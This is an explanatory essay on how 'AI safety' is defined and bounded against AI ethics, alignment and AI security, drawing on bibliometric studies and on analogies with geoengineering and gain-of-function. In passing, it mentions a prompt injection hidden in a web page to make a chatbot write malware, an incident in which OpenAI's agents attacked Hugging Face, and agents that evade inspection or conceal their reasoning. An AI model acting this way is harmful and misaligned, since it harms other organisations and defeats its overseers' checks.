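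Ethics researchers would also have to accept that only part of their work counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude much research on power, legitimacy and justice because its main purpose isn't to prevent harm. For example, someone may deserve an explanation when a computer refuses them a loan, even if the explanation prevents no future mistakes. If a researcher studied both biased lending and the right to an explanation, only her work on biased lending would count as AI safety.

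Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, support the broad use of "AI safety" with a review of published research. They worry that equating AI safety with preventing extinction shuts out researchers with other motives and turns people who doubt the extinction risk against safety measures in general. They found 2,783 papers by searching two large databases for a term for AI or machine learning combined with a word beginning "safe," "robust" or "align," and by following references from 11 influential papers. After screening titles, abstracts and then full texts, they kept the 383 papers that were mainly about AI, gave a need for safe AI as a motive, and applied to more than one narrow use.

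They sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example when an image classifier fails because some of its training pictures were mislabeled. The next largest dealt with poor monitoring of AI systems, including the difficulty of seeing why a model gave an answer. The smallest was "undesirable behavior," which included some papers on extinction.

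The search words help to explain this order. Statisticians call a method "robust" if it tolerates bad data, so a search for that word will find many papers about bad data. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not search for "fair" or "bias," so their review can't show how much research on discrimination belongs under AI safety. They also left out the internet forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and most preprints, where much of the work on extinction appears. The search ended on November 1, 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. They acknowledge most of these limits. Their review refutes the claim that all AI safety research is about extinction, but it can't show what share of the research is.

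### Different harms, different methods

The main objection to treating AI safety as one broad field is that its members would need different skills and institutions. A researcher needs volunteers and several months to find out whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier, but needs access to a model's internal calculations to find out whether it conceals its reasoning. Reviewers trained in one kind of study may not recognize good work in the other.

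*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them. Researchers of all kinds agreed that studies of people provide valuable evidence about AI's harms but disagreed about which methods produce valid results. Technical researchers tended to value studies of people less and to work with other disciplines less often. One interviewee complained that people "have this obsession with a single metric." Most invitations went to people who attend a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so the sample probably underrepresents researchers who avoid the other field.

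Bo and colleagues also give an example of what can go wrong when engineers work alone. Explainable AI researchers built tools to show users why a model had reached its decision, assuming that the explanations would help users work well with the model. Later experiments showed that the explanations could make users rely on the model too much and make worse decisions. The engineers couldn't have discovered this by improving the explanations, because the mistake was in their assumption about users.

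Separate teams can also interfere with each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 comparison of the two fields cites a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech made language models more biased against marginalized groups. A team that measured only toxicity would have reported an improvement. The objection is therefore a good reason for separate training and expert reviewers, but a poor reason to let each team approve its own safeguards.

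Research fields can share a name and still use different methods. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which runs the conference where Bo and colleagues recruited, includes both safety and ethics in its name, but according to Roytburg and Miller, its call for papers still tends to divide them into separate tracks.

### Narrower and newer names

Researchers who worry about extinction have tried several ways to separate their work from the rest of AI safety, including calling it "alignment." A contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *Resolved: Who Else Prefers AI Alignment to AI Safety*, traces the term to "the value alignment problem," a phrase in a November 2014 essay by Stuart Russell. Rob Bensinger took it from the essay, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and Paul Christiano used it in 2016, though Christiano still preferred "AI control" for the problem of keeping systems from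 competently pursuing the wrong goal. In 2018 a newsletter and the Alignment Forum used "alignment" in their titles, but engineers soon began to use the word for making chatbots obedient.

The other names divide the field in different places.

| Name | What it picks out | What its users gain | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI safety | Dangers from systems with general intelligence | It excludes self-driving cars and lending software | Nobody agrees on what counts as AGI, and a specialized system could also help cause a catastrophe |
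| Existential safety | Dangers about as bad as extinction, or worse | It limits the field by how serious the harm is | People who doubt the danger have little reason to join |
| AI notkilleveryoneism | Keeping AI from killing everyone | Nobody can mistake it for content moderation | It sounds like a joke |
| AI security | Deliberate attacks on AI systems | It has established methods and appeals to governments | It leaves out accidents and mistaken goals |

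Safety researchers don't always treat "AGI safety" as a separate field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that Samuel Bowman, in an introduction to the subject, used the term interchangeably with "AI safety," while acknowledging that "AI safety" could also mean something broader. A reader who sees both terms in one document might not realize that the writer is using "AI safety" in the narrow sense.

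Burden and colleagues define "existential safety" more precisely, as preventing risks whose moral significance is comparable to or greater than that of human extinction. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might qualify even if nobody died. They also describe the field as maturing from "pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline." Like Tyndall, they are claiming scientific respect for their work, in this case by contrasting it with the field's own past.

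Yudkowsky and others have used "AI notkilleveryoneism" facetiously, according to the glossary *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control*. The term would be very hard to dilute, because it is so plain that no company could use it to advertise a better hate-speech filter. But that plainness also keeps it out of the institutions its users want to influence, since a civil servant could hardly put it in the title of a government program and an academic might not want it on a grant application.

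*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as resisting deliberate attacks. The paper uses the example of a message from Alice to Bob to show why protection against accidents doesn't stop an attacker. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation to see whether anything has changed. But an attacker, Eve, can rewrite the message and calculate a new checksum, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

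Under this division, a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training has a safety problem. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page to make the chatbot write malicious software has exploited a security problem. Bias and extinction both stay under safety, so the division doesn't help anyone who wants to separate them. Lin and colleagues grant that using "AI safety" broadly can be useful in public debate, and ask for more precision mainly from researchers and regulators.

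The division between safety and security is hardest to apply when an AI system works against its own makers. The harm is a safety problem because the makers didn't intend it, but they may need security engineering to stop it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the attack was both a safety failure at OpenAI and a security breach at Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues accept that each kind of failure can cause the other. Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't follow their division, since it still studies loss of control, which they would class as safety.

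### Refusing membership

Many researchers on bias and accountability don't want to join AI safety, however broadly someone defines it. Emily Bender's objection to the word "schism" was partly a refusal to join. The main conference for such research is called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. According to Roytburg and Miller, when a system fails, a safety researcher tends to ask whether it had the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher asks who chose the objective and whether the system repeats an old injustice. If the ethics researcher's questions are the right ones, getting a system to follow its instructions more faithfully could make matters worse.

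Ethics researchers who refuse the "AI safety" label remain free to criticize safety teams at AI companies, and a company can't count their work as part of its own safety effort. They also risk losing money and influence when governments fund "safety." It is hard to say how much they have lost. British and American officials removed bias from their AI institutes' work in 2025, so accepting the label might have helped for only about a year.

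Many safety engineers think AI researchers borrowed the word "safety" from their field without adopting the field's methods. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, teaches that safety is a property of a whole system, not of any one component. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the legs sent a brief false signal as they unfolded, which the software registered as a landing, so it shut off the engines. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but nobody had accounted for how they would interact.

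From this point of view, it makes little sense to ask whether a language model is safe, because the same model could be harmless in a word game and deadly in an ambulance dispatch office. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Deborah Raji and the engineer Roel Dobbe applied similar reasoning to real accidents. They found that the vocabulary of the 2016 paper described some of what had gone wrong, but that investigators also needed to look at the people and organizations around the machine.

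Some engineers want to bring AI safety into their own field. Gieryn would call this an attempt to extend a profession's authority. These engineers have a good deal to offer because they know how to look for hazards before an accident happens. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of an autonomous AI agent that causes harm on its own. Unlike a bridge, such an agent might try to get around an inspection.

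### How separate the communities are

In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller tested how far apart safety and ethics researchers are. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences, they kept the 11,831 that matched at least one of their 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to screen titles and abstracts and remove papers that weren't mainly about either subject, which left 6,442. They labeled the 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords "pure safety," the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords "pure ethics," and the 609 that matched both "mixed."

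Some of the keyword assignments are debatable. "Explainability" and "AI transparency" count as safety, while "transparency" alone counts as ethics. "Testing" and "validation" count as safety, although fairness researchers also test and validate their methods. In a trial on 225 papers, the safety keywords matched 41% of the papers that didn't belong under safety, and the ethics keywords matched 56% of those that didn't belong under ethics. The language model later removed many irrelevant papers, but the final labels still came from the keywords.

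Roytburg and Miller labelled authors as safety or ethics based on all their papers. If each label required papers in only that field, a safety author could never have written with an ethics author, because the joint paper would give at least one of them a mixed record, whichever keywords it matched. The share of collaborations within one field would then be 100%. Roytburg and Miller report 83.1%, so they must have sorted authors in some looser way, perhaps by which keywords their papers matched more often. They don't explain how in their description of the method.

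Even so, the separation is probably real. If authors in two groups of similar size chose collaborators without regard to field, only about half of all collaborations would stay within one group. But researchers usually work with people who study the same subject. Without a comparison with two ordinary specialties, such as translation and speech recognition, we can't tell whether safety and ethics researchers avoid each other or simply study different things.

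The claim that a few people connect the fields has weaker support. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers and checked how many ran through the best-connected authors. They then shuffled the field labels at random while keeping the network of collaborations the same.

| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains between the fields that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
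| Chains between the fields that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

A few prolific authors would carry most of the connections between the fields even if the labels were assigned at random. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains running through the top 1% fell to zero, with both real and shuffled labels. The top 1% is only about 46 people, so the 100 removed probably included most or all of them. Chains between the fields still existed, and 81.8% of them ran through the top 5%.

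The last row of the table is better evidence of a gap between safety and ethics researchers, but it doesn't show two close-knit camps. Within five steps, 23.6% of safety pairs were connected, compared with 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each side and 15.0% of ethics pairs. The ethics side seems to consist of many small groups, which may explain why many people speak for it and nobody can accept or refuse a name on its behalf.

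Open hostility between AI ethics and AI safety is rare in research papers. In their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how much each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 32 papers as radical confrontation, 59 as critical bridging (working on a shared problem while admitting disagreements) and 72 as coexistence (the fields appear side by side without much contact). Confrontation made up 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers.

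The researchers classed the remaining 95.4% as "disengagement," which they define as a deliberate refusal to engage. That definition doesn't fit most of these papers. Three-quarters of all the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field, and someone writing about mislabeled pictures, for example, has no reason to. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers' own scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores. Even so, the dispute between the two fields takes up very little of what either publishes.

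### How carbon removal left "geoengineering"

Climate scientists faced a similar choice over "geoengineering," a name for deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate that covered two very different ideas. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air, for example by planting forests or using machines. It deals with the cause of warming, but slowly and often at great expense. Solar geoengineering would reflect some sunlight into space, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It could cool the planet quickly and fairly cheaply, but carbon dioxide would keep building up, and temperatures could jump if the spraying stopped.

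In 2009, Britain's Royal Society used the word "geoengineering" for both removing carbon dioxide from the air and reflecting more sunlight back to space, while carefully distinguishing the two. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, did much the same in 2013. In its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the IPCC considered the two separately and explained in the glossary that it would therefore not use the word "geoengineering."

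Policy on carbon removal then moved quickly. In 2021 Congress provided $3.5 billion for centers that would capture carbon dioxide from the air, and in 2022 it raised the tax credit for capturing and storing a ton of it to as much as $180. The change of name may have helped, because politicians could support carbon removal without appearing to support sunlight reflection. But governments would have needed carbon removal under any name, because they were adopting net-zero targets and the IPCC's pathways to 1.5°C all relied on some of it.

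Solar geoengineering benefited less from being separated from carbon removal. In 2019 Switzerland asked the United Nations Environment Assembly to study the governance of both, and some delegates objected to treating them together. In 2024 Switzerland submitted a proposal limited to reflecting sunlight, and had to withdraw that too. The following year, Florida banned "geoengineering and weather modification," grouping solar geoengineering with cloud seeding, a decades-old method of encouraging rain.

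Critics of carbon removal now fear that oil companies will use the promise of future removal to justify continued drilling, and Occidental Petroleum bought a leading air-capture company in 2023. This argument is more useful than the old one because it concerns something carbon removal might cause. Under the new name, people still disagree about whether the technology is a good idea, but they no longer have to argue about spraying particles into the atmosphere as well.

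### Virologists and "gain-of-function"

Geneticists use "gain-of-function" for a mutation that gives a gene or organism a new or stronger ability. In 2011 two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and the phrase soon became a public name for experiments that might start a pandemic. Virologists objected that, taken literally, the term also covers adapting a flu virus to grow well in eggs to make vaccines.

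The breadth of the name affected research funding. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS that might make the viruses more dangerous or contagious in mammals. The National Institutes of Health stopped 21 projects, then let ten resume. Some researchers had only wanted to adapt the MERS virus to infect mice so they could test treatments.

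US officials replaced the term "gain-of-function" when they ended the pause on funding such research in 2017. The new rules applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens," meaning germs that are likely to spread widely and cause serious disease, and that scientists have made more contagious or more harmful. The new definition changed policy because reviewers now had to ask about a particular danger. Only a handful of projects went through the special review in the next few years. Virologists could see this as proof that the old term had covered much harmless work, while critics thought the new definition let dangerous experiments avoid review.

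Politicians kept using the old name. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, of funding gain-of-function research in Wuhan, China. Fauci replied that the work didn't meet the official definition. Paul was using a broader definition, so both could be right. Neither definition could show whether the experiments had been wise or had anything to do with the origin of COVID-19.

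In May 2025 President Trump signed an order to stop federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and certain other countries, and to pause it elsewhere until officials wrote new rules. The word "dangerous" implies that some gain-of-function research isn't, as virologists had argued. But the order also brought back the name that officials had dropped eight years earlier, and virologists again had to find out which of their experiments it covered.
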